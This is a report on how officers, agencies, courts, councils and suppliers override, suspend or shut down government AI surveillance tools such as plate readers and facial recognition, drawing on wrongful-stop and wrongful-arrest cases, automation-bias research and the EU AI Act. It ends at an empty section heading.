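# Human control and shutdown of government-operated AI surveillance systems

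## What government AI surveillance systems do and where a person can stop them

Police forces, border agencies and welfare offices use software to sort through more cars, faces, sounds and benefit claims than their staff could check by hand. A predictive monitoring system, in the broad sense, is software that processes data about people or places and outputs alerts, matches or risk scores for officials to act on. An alert is a single output that prompts an official to look at or act on a person, vehicle or place. The operating agency is the public body that uses the system, such as a police force, and the supplier is the company that provides, hosts or owns it.

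People can stop a government AI surveillance system at several points, from an officer who disregards one alert to a parliament that bans the whole practice. Each has power over a different part of the system, so this section describes the parts first.

### One sighting, from camera to storage

An automated licence plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that records passing vehicles, compares their plates with a watchlist, which American police call a hotlist, and stores the sightings for later searches. Other surveillance systems use watchlists of faces or names. Flock Safety, the supplier at the centre of recent American disputes over these cameras, says it works with over 5,000 law enforcement agencies.

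On a Sunday in late June 2026, four police cars boxed in a Range Rover outside a department store in Plymouth, Minnesota, because Flock's cameras had matched its plate to one listed as stolen. The driver, Feder, was a car reviewer who had the Range Rover on loan from the manufacturer, and nobody had stolen anything. His account, *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, lets readers follow the sighting through every stage.

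The first stage is collection, in which a camera photographs each passing car and software turns the picture into text. According to Lieberman (2026), in *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, an article on Flock's site, the record also includes the time, the location and, where the software can make them out, the car's make, colour and body type. This stage uses machine learning, with software trained on example images to recognise characters and car shapes. Lieberman puts the accuracy of the character reading at over 96%. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*, took another company figure, 99%, and calculated that at 20 billion scans a month it would still mean 200 million errors a month. Most of those errors should not trigger an alert, because a misread plate does so only if the wrong characters match a watchlist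 entry.

The software simply looks up the plate's characters in a list. People decide what is on the list and what counts as a match. Many entries come from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of stolen property and wanted people. EFF, the American digital rights group, says each agency uses a drop-down menu in Flock's administrative interface to choose which of the database's categories, including immigration violations, trigger alerts.

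The database entry that matched Feder's plate was wrong. Jaguar Land Rover had reported losing a New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The Plymouth police chief said the 24 June entry was incomplete, according to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop*. It read 34 DTM, without the 03. Feder's plate was 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in much smaller type.

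Feder concluded that the software had failed to register the small digits. A Flock spokesman quoted in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) said that full-size digits would have made no difference, because police sometimes have only part of a plate at first and the company therefore set the system to report partial matches. By that account, the machine learning worked, and a matching rule that people had chosen produced the alert. Flock has an obvious interest in saying so, and Hoggard (2026), in *Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*, blamed the camera. But if the company is right, preventing what happened to Feder would have required a stricter matching rule, a corrected entry or a more careful officer rather than a better character reader.

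Alerts then go to the police, who can receive many each day. Corcoran, a small city near Plymouth, has nine cameras. Flock Safety's public statistics page, *Corcoran MN PD*, shows 120,547 different vehicles and 1,633 watchlist hits in 30 days, or about 54 hits a day. Someone has to decide which hits warrant sending a patrol car.

That decision is the first point at which a person can stop the process. Lieberman writes that an alert is a lead that a human must review and corroborate before anyone acts on it. The local rule, Plymouth Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2024), was less strict, stating that an officer "should" verify an alert through state and national databases "if practicable" before acting on the alert alone. That check might have helped little, since a search for 34 DTM would have led back to the same faulty entry. An officer would have learned more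 by comparing the entry with the photograph of the plate.

The officers had followed the car for days but kept losing it because Feder parked in his garage. After stopping him, they checked the vehicle identification number, which came back clean, and spoke to Jaguar Land Rover by phone for about ten minutes. They let the couple go after roughly an hour. The officers had overruled the alert, but the entry that caused it was still there, and only the Los Angeles police could correct the original report. An officer warned Feder to drive straight home because police in the next town might well stop him again, and said that cameras around Minnesota were tracking four other cars with similar plates.

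In the last stage, the system stores each sighting, whether or not the car set off an alert. Flock deletes sightings after 30 days unless the customer needs a different period. The Minnesota Legislature's *Automated License Plate Readers* limits storage to 60 days for data unconnected to an active criminal investigation. Until the data is deleted, officers can search it for where a car has been. Agencies can also give one another access to their records, as Corcoran does for Plymouth and three other forces.

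Nobody keeps an official count of how often the chain ends in a wrongful stop. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public interest law firm critical of the cameras, found at least 27 cases since 2018 in news reports and court records, most of them since 2023. That count is a minimum, because not every case reaches the press or the courts. The causes also vary. The Nation's *Defund the Police Algorithms* describes seven police cars pulling over a Californian family after a plate reader flagged their car. Someone had swapped their plate for another, so neither the list nor the software was at fault.

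### The main kinds of system

Plate readers are the most common example in the American record, but the other systems follow the same sequence of collection, matching or scoring, alert and decision.

Live facial recognition compares faces on camera with a watchlist in real time. A machine-learning model turns each face into a set of numbers, and the software measures how close those numbers are to the numbers for each face on the list. People set how close the numbers must be to count as a match. *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) describes 200 cameras in New Orleans that were on private property and did not belong to the police. They sent video to a nonprofit, Project NOLA, whose system sent alerts to police officers. A 2022 city ordinance had limited police use of facial recognition to certain violent crimes, but it was written on the assumption that the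 police would run the searches. In April 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union reported that the police were still using live facial recognition despite the ordinance.

Some plate readers now come with pattern detection, which searches stored sightings for suspicious movements and needs no watchlist. PBS's *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the US Border Patrol uses an algorithm that flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objected that Flock had begun selling a similar function to local police. According to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*, the company is now testing software that combines vehicle movements with police files and commercial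 identity records and answers typed requests.

An alert from pattern detection is harder to overrule than a watchlist match because an officer can check a plate against a watchlist entry but has nothing as definite to check for a "suspicious" journey. Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* reports that an FBI agent stopped Grace Knowles on her way from Virginia to Florida in September 2025 and told her that a system had flagged her travel. He doubted that she had been to New Orleans because the system had no sighting of her car there, so she showed him a museum pamphlet. Drivers may also never learn that there was an alert. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns*, which summarises an ACLU report, notes that in some cases officers concealed the real reason for the stop.

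Gunshot detection uses microphones on roofs and poles. The software uses geometry to locate a bang from the times it reached each microphone, then classifies the sound as a gunshot or something else, usually with machine learning. Officers sent to the location after an alert may meet people who had nothing to do with the noise.

Predictive policing systems are either place-based or person-based. Place-based systems use past crime records to score city blocks or grid squares by expected crime, and commanders send patrols accordingly. Person-based systems score individuals by their expected risk of committing or suffering a crime. Some of these products use machine learning, while others use older statistical methods or a simple points table. The ACLU of Colorado (2025) describes the standard objection, which is that these tools create a feedback loop. Biased policing produces biased records,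 a model built on those records sends police back to the same neighbourhoods, and the patrols produce more biased records. The organisation campaigns against these tools, but the loop can arise with any system that learns from recorded crime and also influences where police go to record it.

Welfare agencies score claims for risk, and border agencies score travellers. The score may come from a trained model or from fixed rules, such as a rule that flags a mismatch between two databases. A high score typically leads a caseworker to open an investigation or a border officer to pull the traveller aside for questioning.

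Most documented shutdowns of these systems concern cameras, sensors and databases with an added predictive layer. There is less evidence on purely predictive systems, which score people or places from records that an agency already holds. One likely reason is that residents can see a camera and complain about it, while an agency can start or stop using a risk score without anyone outside the agency noticing.

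### Four ways to intervene

An override is a human decision not to follow one output while the system keeps running, as when the Plymouth officers released Feder.

A suspension halts the whole system but is meant to be temporary or conditional. In Minnesota, for example, if an audit leads the state's commissioner of administration to find a pattern of substantial noncompliance, the police force must immediately stop using all its plate readers until the commissioner allows them back. In the meantime, the force needs a fallback procedure, a way of working without the system.

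A shutdown stops the whole system with no planned restart. Taylor, Texas, ended its Flock contract and disabled eight cameras after its police found them of little use in solving crime, according to FOX 7 Austin's *City of Taylor terminates contract with Flock Safety*. The police chief said the city might reconsider the technology if Flock addressed the city's concerns about data security.

A system can be shut down without ending its authorisation, the legal permission from a statute, council vote or court that an agency needs to use it. If the authorisation is withdrawn, restarting the system is unlawful until somebody grants permission again. An authorisation with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless it is renewed. Some authorisations carry conditions. In Minnesota, a police force may not use plate readers without a written policy, under the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated License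 Plate Reader Policy*. Others are granted with little public notice. In Coralville, Iowa, the council approved a budget after a presentation that mentioned plate readers on one slide, and the police chief then signed a two-year, $36,000 contract. Many residents first heard of it a month later, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Coralville terminates Flock license plate reader contract after months of public outcry* (2026).

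Politicians do not use these words consistently. The council of Eastpointe, Michigan, voted 4–1 to terminate its Flock contract, but in WXYZ's *Eastpointe ends Flock camera contract amid misuse allegations against police staff*, the mayor who had proposed the motion speaks of suspending the cameras until better policies are in place. By the definitions above, that is a suspension, regardless of what happened to the contract. The conditions for a restart show whether a system has been suspended or terminated more reliably than the headline does.

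### Who holds each power

The division below is typical of the United States and broadly of other democracies, though local law can move a power to a different row.

| Who | What they can usually do | What this leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Officer or caseworker | Override one alert | The watchlist entry or score behind it, and the same alert in other agencies |
| Agency head | Suspend or shut down the agency's own use; correct its own watchlist entries | The authorisation, and other agencies' systems |
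| Mayor or minister | Order a suspension where the agency answers to them; propose a shutdown | The authorisation, if a council or parliament granted it |
| Court | Exclude evidence; forbid a use or a whole system | Agencies and places outside the court's reach; often the equipment |
| Legislature or council | Grant, limit or withdraw authorisation; end funding or a contract | Systems under another government or in private hands |
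| Supplier | Cut off a customer or remove a function | The agency's legal permission, and its freedom to buy elsewhere |

A council voting to end a programme can easily overlook the right-hand column. When the city council of Flagstaff, Arizona, ended its programme in December 2025, the police deactivated the city's 11 cameras at once. But KNAU's *Flagstaff City Council ends automated license plate camera program* (2025) reported that Northern Arizona University, state agencies and some private businesses kept using their own cameras in and near the city.

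A court ruling can be narrower still. On 1 October 2026 a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, held that police had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches when they looked up a driver's location history without a warrant. She also found that they had no grounds to prolong the stop, and excluded the resulting evidence, including about 41 kg of methamphetamine. The ruling left the cameras in place. Pplware's *Como redes de câmaras inteligentes já ajudam a polícia a identificar condutores* notes that it does not bind other courts, and Flock expects an appeal court to reverse it.

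Suppliers can act faster than any of these bodies, and in many places at once. In August 2025, Flock Safety announced in *Ensuring Local Compliance* that it had paused all its pilot projects with federal agencies, after admitting that it had communicated poorly about them. No court or council had ordered the pause, and Flock did not need approval from one to end it. A lawyer quoted in the Institute for Justice's *Public Interest Law Firm Responds to Flock Safety Pausing Federal Access* (2025) expected the pause to do very little.

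Plymouth used several of these powers in turn. Its council voted on 22 September 2026 to end the Flock contract, three months after the stop in the car park. According to the chief's account in Tom's Hardware's *Police Chief physically unplugs Flock cameras after the company ignores contract cancellation*, the police suspended their own user accounts the next morning, then unplugged the cameras after more than a week without a reply from the company's head office.

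## Overriding a single alert

An override is the quickest way to intervene, because an officer who doubts an alert can disregard it without anyone's approval. Agencies and suppliers cite this step when they defend their systems. After the Plymouth stop, Flock said police should combine an alert with other evidence and not stop a car because of the alert alone, according to CBS News' *Plymouth City Council votes to terminate contract with Flock*. The protection this check gives depends on how often the alerts are wrong and how often the person checking them notices the errors.

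### What an official needs in order to say no

To overrule an output, an official needs time to examine it, evidence from outside the system, the authority to reject it, and some confidence that they won't be punished for doing so. Many offices lack at least one of these. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, tries to explain why in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. Two concern the technology. One is that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and the other is that it will hand unusual cases to a person. A system does this only if its designers built in a handover, and otherwise a doubtful case looks like any other. The remaining ten assumptions concern people and how they work with machines, and include the beliefs that operators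 know what to do, have working controls and want the right outcome.

Officers using live facial recognition in the street have the least time to review an alert, because the flagged person is walking away while they compare two faces. The EDPS cites a 2017 paper on decision aids in aviation, in which Cummings notes that people tend not to look for information that contradicts the computer's answer and that time pressure can make this worse. The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question. For example, judging whether a driver is committing an offence takes longer than confirming that a photograph shows a person driving.

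Extra time does little to help an official who can see only the score. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. A caseworker who cannot calculate a risk score by hand cannot check the calculation either, but can look for a fact that the system did not have. The museum pamphlet that Grace Knowles showed an FBI agent provided such a fact.

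An explanation supplied by the software is a poor substitute for checking the alert. An official who can follow the reasoning may feel that the checking is already done. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning model. They chose the right treatment less often when the recommendation was wrong and came with a short, easily understood explanation.

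Staff can have the authority to override a system on paper but not in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a profiling algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

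The penalty for disagreeing with an alert can be informal. An official who wrongly dismisses a high risk score has made a personal mistake despite a warning on file, while one who wrongly accepts it has followed procedure. Performance targets can also discourage officials from disagreeing. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income welfare claimants had reported and issued debt notices for the differences. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without a proper review.

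### How often alerts are right

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on how accurate the software is and how rare wanted people are in the crowd.

In a hypothetical example, 10 million people walk past a camera, and 1,000 of them (1 in 10,000) are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of those 1,000, which gives 900 correct alerts. It also raises a false alert for 1 in 10,000 of the people not on the watchlist, which gives about 1,000 false alerts. The positive predictive value, or share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 900 out of about 1,900, or about 47%. More than half of the alerts are wrong, even though the false alert rate is only 0.01%.

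As a formula, with *p* for the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *d* for the share of those that the software detects, and *f* for the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags:

positive predictive value = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same camera's alerts would be correct about 90% of the time if 1 passer-by in 1,000 were on the watchlist, but only about 8% of the time if 1 in 100,000 were. A police force can therefore change how reliable its alerts are without changing the software, by moving the camera to another street or revising the watchlist.

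Now put a person between the alert and the stop. The table follows the same 1,900 alerts past two imaginary reviewers.

| Who checks the alerts | Correct alerts acted on | False alerts acted on | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| A reviewer who rejects 80% of false alerts and 10% of correct ones | 810 | 200 | 80% |
| A reviewer who rejects 20% of false alerts and 2% of correct ones | 882 | 800 | 52% |

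An agency with either reviewer could truthfully say that a person examines every alert. But the stricter reviewer prevents 800 wrongful stops and lets 90 wanted people go, while the more lenient one prevents 200 and lets 18 go. How to trade wrongful stops against missed suspects is a policy decision, and an agency that has never measured its reviewers has made that decision without knowing how many of each will result.

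A reviewer's approval multiplies the odds that an alert is correct by the share of correct alerts the reviewer approves divided by the share of false alerts they approve. This ratio is 4.5 for the stricter reviewer (0.9 divided by 0.2) and about 1.2 for the other. For someone who approves 95% of both correct and false alerts, it is exactly 1, so the check only adds delay.

Published error rates are easy to misread because "false positive rate" can mean the share of innocent people whom a system flags or the share of its alerts that are wrong. In the example, the first is 0.01% and the second is 53%. A lawsuit over an arrest at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, has produced a dispute about the share of alerts that are wrong. The casino's security director testified that the rate was around 10%, while a former guard put it closer to 50%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability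 in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. If the guard is right, the casino's alerts were about as reliable as those from the camera in the example.

The guard also recalled false matches with similarity scores of 100%. The score is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. An officer who reads it as a probability will be far too confident in the match.

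Police also use facial recognition after a crime, searching a database of photographs for a face from security footage. False matches are a greater risk here because the search returns a list of the most similar faces whether or not the culprit is among them. Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, was wrongfully arrested after a search flagged him as a 93% match for a man who had tried to lure a child out of a restaurant 300 miles away. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) cites his complaint, which notes that every candidate on the list is wrong if the real suspect is not in the database. A detective cannot tell from the scores alone whether the suspect is missing.

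### What reviewers do in practice

A 2019 University of Essex study examined facial recognition trials by London's Metropolitan Police. The force has since replaced the software, but the study remains useful because outside researchers watched officers decide which alerts to believe. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray attended six of the ten trial deployments and were able to analyse 42 alerts. Officers judged 26 of them credible and rejected the other 16. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that 14 of those stopped were not the person on the watchlist. Only 8 of the 42 alerts, or 19%, led to a confirmed match.

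Even if all 16 rejections were right, which nobody established, officers caught only about half of the 30 known false alerts and acted on the other 14. The researchers described a presumption to intervene, meaning that officers were inclined to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless they saw a clear reason not to. The force preferred to measure false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which gave an error rate of 0.1%. Both figures can be correct because the force's figure describes the risk to a passer-by, while the other describes the risk that a person whom officers stop is innocent.

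The force's more recent figures are far better. In its annual report on live facial recognition for September 2024 to September 2025, the force recorded 2,077 alerts from about 3.1 million faces and classed ten as false. This gives a positive predictive value of 99.5%, with roughly one false alert for every 315,000 faces. The software is much less prone to false alerts than the illustrative camera, and people on the watchlist also turned up more often, with about one correct alert for every 1,500 faces. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are weak evidence of the size of any disparity, but they are a reason to look for one. The figures come from the force itself and leave out anyone on the watchlist whom the cameras missed.

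The EDPS notes that people who monitor systems that rarely fail grow less vigilant over time. An officer reviewing alerts in London could work many deployments without seeing a false one. The ten people who were falsely flagged therefore depended on officers who had good reason to expect the system to be right.

Spain's interior ministry uses a system called VioGén to estimate the danger that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. The score helps to determine how much protection the police give her. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Under the protocol that the foundation examined in 2022, officers could raise the score but not lower it, which reflects a judgement that underestimating the danger is the worse mistake. Human review could therefore correct only scores that were too low.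 An officer who thought a score too high had to leave it, even if that drew protection away from somebody in greater danger.

The 95% figure does not by itself show that officers defer to the machine, though it is often cited as proof. If VioGén were right 95% of the time, officers who agreed with it in 95% of cases might be doing their job perfectly. In the illustrative example, the lenient reviewer agrees with the software on 89% of alerts and the strict one on only 53%, and both figures would rise if the alerts were better. To tell deference from justified agreement, an auditor would have to know how often officers changed the scores that were wrong. As a precaution in the meantime, the EDPS proposes that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and set their safeguards accordingly.

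### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead a person to reject it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and mentions automation bias by name. Experiments can isolate the bias better than field data can because the researchers know which outputs are wrong.

The results for public officials are more mixed than the warnings suggest. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a fictional decision about teachers' contracts. They saw a prediction about each teacher, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that contradicted it. Participants, including the civil servants, were no more likely to follow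 the algorithm than the expert.

That finding is evidence against the idea that officials give computers special authority. It does not show that officials scrutinise advice well, since they may defer to software and human experts alike. The timing may also have affected the results. The researchers surveyed the civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, so officials were probably more alert to such problems than usual. Members of the public in an earlier round were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, but the civil servants were not.

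In another experiment, reported in *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition, and adding an explanation did not affect their trust. Such selective trust is a poor safeguard against errors that look plausible, because a false alert about someone an officer already suspects would get the least scrutiny.

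The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers would filter out unfair recommendations in a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, so the results bear on officials only by analogy. Some participants received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that feature. According to the EDPS, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who has the time, information and formal authority to override an alert may still not do so if the organisation appears to want something else.

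Even experts can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when the suggestion was wrong.

Some changes to working practice look promising. An agency can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the system's. This makes them less likely to defer to the system and leaves a record of how often the two differ. The method works better for a caseworker reviewing a file than for an officer responding to a live alert. Training that exposes staff to actual failures of the system can reduce automation bias. A second reviewer can also help, particularly if neither reviewer knows what the other has decided, because a reviewer who sees an earlier decision may repeat its mistake.

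Airport security has a method that would fill the gap in the VioGén figures. Screening software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells operators whether they caught or missed them. This is meant to keep operators attentive, but the results also measure how well they perform. A police force could similarly slip known false matches into the queue and count how many its officers reject, since the value of the human check depends on that number.

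Improving the reviewers does not make poor software acceptable. The EDPS considers it a mistake to justify using a defective system by treating human oversight as a safety net. The scholar Ben Green has developed this objection into a broader critique of oversight rules.

### A wrong entry in Plymouth

The stop in Plymouth on 28 June 2026 shows that officers can have several days and full authority to overrule a false alert and still not do so until they have acted on it. Checking the database again would not have exposed the mistake, because the alert came from a wrong entry in that database. The vehicle identification number was better evidence because it was independent of that entry, but the officers checked it only after they had boxed the car in.

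Once police have stopped a car, overriding the alert prevents further harm but cannot undo the stop. The EDPS makes the same point about systems that select people for arrest or search, where the system may already have caused harm by the time officers release someone. The useful time to override a stolen-car alert is before the patrol cars leave.

The stop did lead to changes at Flock. Feder (2026), in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped*, writes that the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted within two months that its failures had put innocent people at risk, and announced new rules. The city's police were less forthcoming. According to a reader of Feder's who attended a study session before the council's September vote, the police chief had a slide ready about the wrongful stop but planned to show it only if somebody raised the subject, which somebody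 did.

### A false face match in Kentucky

In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, the detective had months to check a face match and allegedly did nothing to check it. Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused on 6 November 2026 to dismiss the claim against the detective. At this early stage of the case, the judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the opinion in detail.

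On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier thought his Texas driving licence was fake and turned him away, and security cameras recorded his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer put a still image through a facial recognition system, which linked it to a police mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Kilmer concluded that the man was Osorio. The images in the court file show that both were Black men with facial hair, but that their head shape, haircut, features and complexion were all different.

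Kilmer swore in a criminal complaint that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. He did not mention facial recognition. A court issued a warrant, and police in Florida arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025. The authorities extradited him to Kentucky, where he stayed in custody until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after Osorio proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

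The omission mattered as much as the match because a judge considering a warrant can also reject an alert, and this one could not weigh the reliability of a face match without knowing there had been one. Meredith reasoned that a warrant does not protect an officer who obtained it with knowingly or recklessly misleading statements if the rest of the complaint would not have justified an arrest. Without the supposed match, Kilmer's complaint described a crime but did not connect Osorio to it.

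The department already had the right policy, which treated facial recognition as a lead that could not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), revised after Osorio's arrest, has a similar rule. Meredith treated the department's policy as evidence that the detective knew he could not rely on the software alone. Meredith also wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

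Kilmer relied on an earlier case, *Snyder v. United States*, in which an appeal court held that failing to verify information does not by itself make an arrest unlawful. Meredith saw two differences. Nobody had accused the officer in *Snyder* of misleading a judge, and the information had come from an FBI file, which an officer has more reason to trust than an unchecked face match. In Plymouth, however, the bad information also came from an FBI database. By Meredith's reasoning, an officer who trusts a wrong entry in such a database probably has a stronger defence than one who trusts a wrong face match, although the innocent person in the car is no better protected from the error.

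Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which shields American officials from personal liability unless they broke a clearly established rule. He argued that no earlier decision had declared it unconstitutional to base probable cause on facial recognition alone. Judge Meredith found the rule established in cases about unreliable evidence and reckless statements, and added that the illegality was obvious anyway. He imagined a detective who walks down a street asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed a bank, and then seeks a warrant based on its answer. He conceded that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but said that trusting either without question is much the same in principle.

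Although the comparison is unfair to good software, whose matches can carry real weight as evidence, it fits the detective's alleged conduct, because someone who never checks a match can't know whether it is reliable. Here, a careful look at two photographs might have been enough to tell.

If the ruling stands, it changes officials' incentives when they decide whether to override an alert. They usually risk blame for rejecting one, but Kilmer now risks paying damages for accepting one. However, the judge did not rule out that later evidence could restore the detective's immunity.

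### When the second piece of evidence comes from the first

Police can meet a corroboration requirement without learning anything new. After a facial recognition search pointed to Porcha Woodruff, Detroit detectives put her photograph in a line-up, and the victim of a carjacking picked her out. Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent ten hours in jail. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy called the arrest troubling but held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown a lack of probable cause. The officer had not been immediately aware of any evidence that ruled Woodruff out.

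The line-up may not have been independent evidence, because facial recognition selects people who resemble the suspect. A witness who then picks the person who looks most like the suspect may only be repeating the software's mistake. Detroit has since stopped making arrests based on line-ups that come from a facial recognition search, a stricter requirement than the one Levy applied.

The same thing happened to Dillon, the Florida man with the 93% match. A restaurant employee picked his photograph out of a line-up, and police obtained a warrant. Evidence independent of the software suggested he was not the suspect. An employee had called the suspect a regular, but Dillon lived five hours away, and a search of licence plate readers found no trace of his car in the area around the time of the crime. His lawyers say that the police ignored this evidence and, according to the ACLU of Florida's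 *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*, concealed it when they applied for the warrant. The organisation counted 15 wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by June 2026. As with wrongful plate reader stops, the count includes only cases that have come to light.

In Reno, the Peppermill Casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger gave the arresting officer a driving licence in his own name, which contradicted the match, but the officer raised the possibility that an employee of the state licensing office had conspired to supply it. The officer later took full responsibility, testifying in January 2026 that an arrest on a face match required corroboration and that there had been none, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

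A prosecutor who could not confirm Killinger's identity had passed the case to another detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body-camera footage of the man the casino had actually banned, saw that he was not Killinger and concluded that the arrest was wrongful. According to court records described by Biometric Update, she was then ordered not to write a report. If nobody records such findings, the people who can suspend a system cannot learn how often it is wrong.

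## How an operating agency stops its own system

An agency can usually stop using a system without asking anyone. Police chiefs and welfare directors decide how their staff work, so they can withdraw a tool with an internal order unless a law requires them to use it. Most of them have no duty to withdraw a tool when it goes wrong. The European Union and the US federal government have both written such duties, though most of the European ones do not apply yet.

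### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the supplier (the "provider") and the operating agency (the "deployer"). Its strictest oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, border control and welfare.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supplier must deliver a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all. Those people must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is harder to picture for a risk-scoring tool than for a machine with moving parts, because the scores the tool has already produced stay in case files and keep influencing caseworkers after someone presses the button.

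Article 14 also has a special rule for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. The agency may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Those authorities are the most likely users of the technology, so a national parliament can remove the check from most of the cases it seems to have been written for.

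The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an agency to suspend a high-risk system if the agency has reason to think that the system, used according to its instructions, could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The agency must also tell the supplier and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay.

That threshold is low, but the agency itself decides whether it has been met. Police forces can also leave sensitive operational data out of their reports, which makes their judgement harder to check. The wording refers to risks that arise when staff follow the system's instructions, so an officer who uses a plate reader to track a former partner would not clearly trigger a suspension. The agency would, however, breach a separate duty to use the system as instructed. Article 26 has no test for when a suspended system may be used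 again.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act leaves the decision to stop live facial recognition only partly to the agency. It bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the police need a fundamental rights impact assessment, an entry in an EU database and prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data and any results.

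Article 26 applies a looser version to searches of recorded footage. The police have up to 48 hours to apply, and if they are refused, they must stop that use of the system and delete the personal data linked to it. They need no authorisation to make a first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. This exception would probably cover a search like the Kentucky detective's. In both versions, a refusal stops only one use of the system, and the force can continue any others.

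The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Articles 14 and 26 were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but less than two weeks before that date the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them. The leasing industry federation Leaseurope explains that the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. Until December 2027, a European police force that doubts its own risk scores therefore has no duty under the AI Act to suspend them, although data protection law may still require it to.

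### The memorandum for US federal agencies

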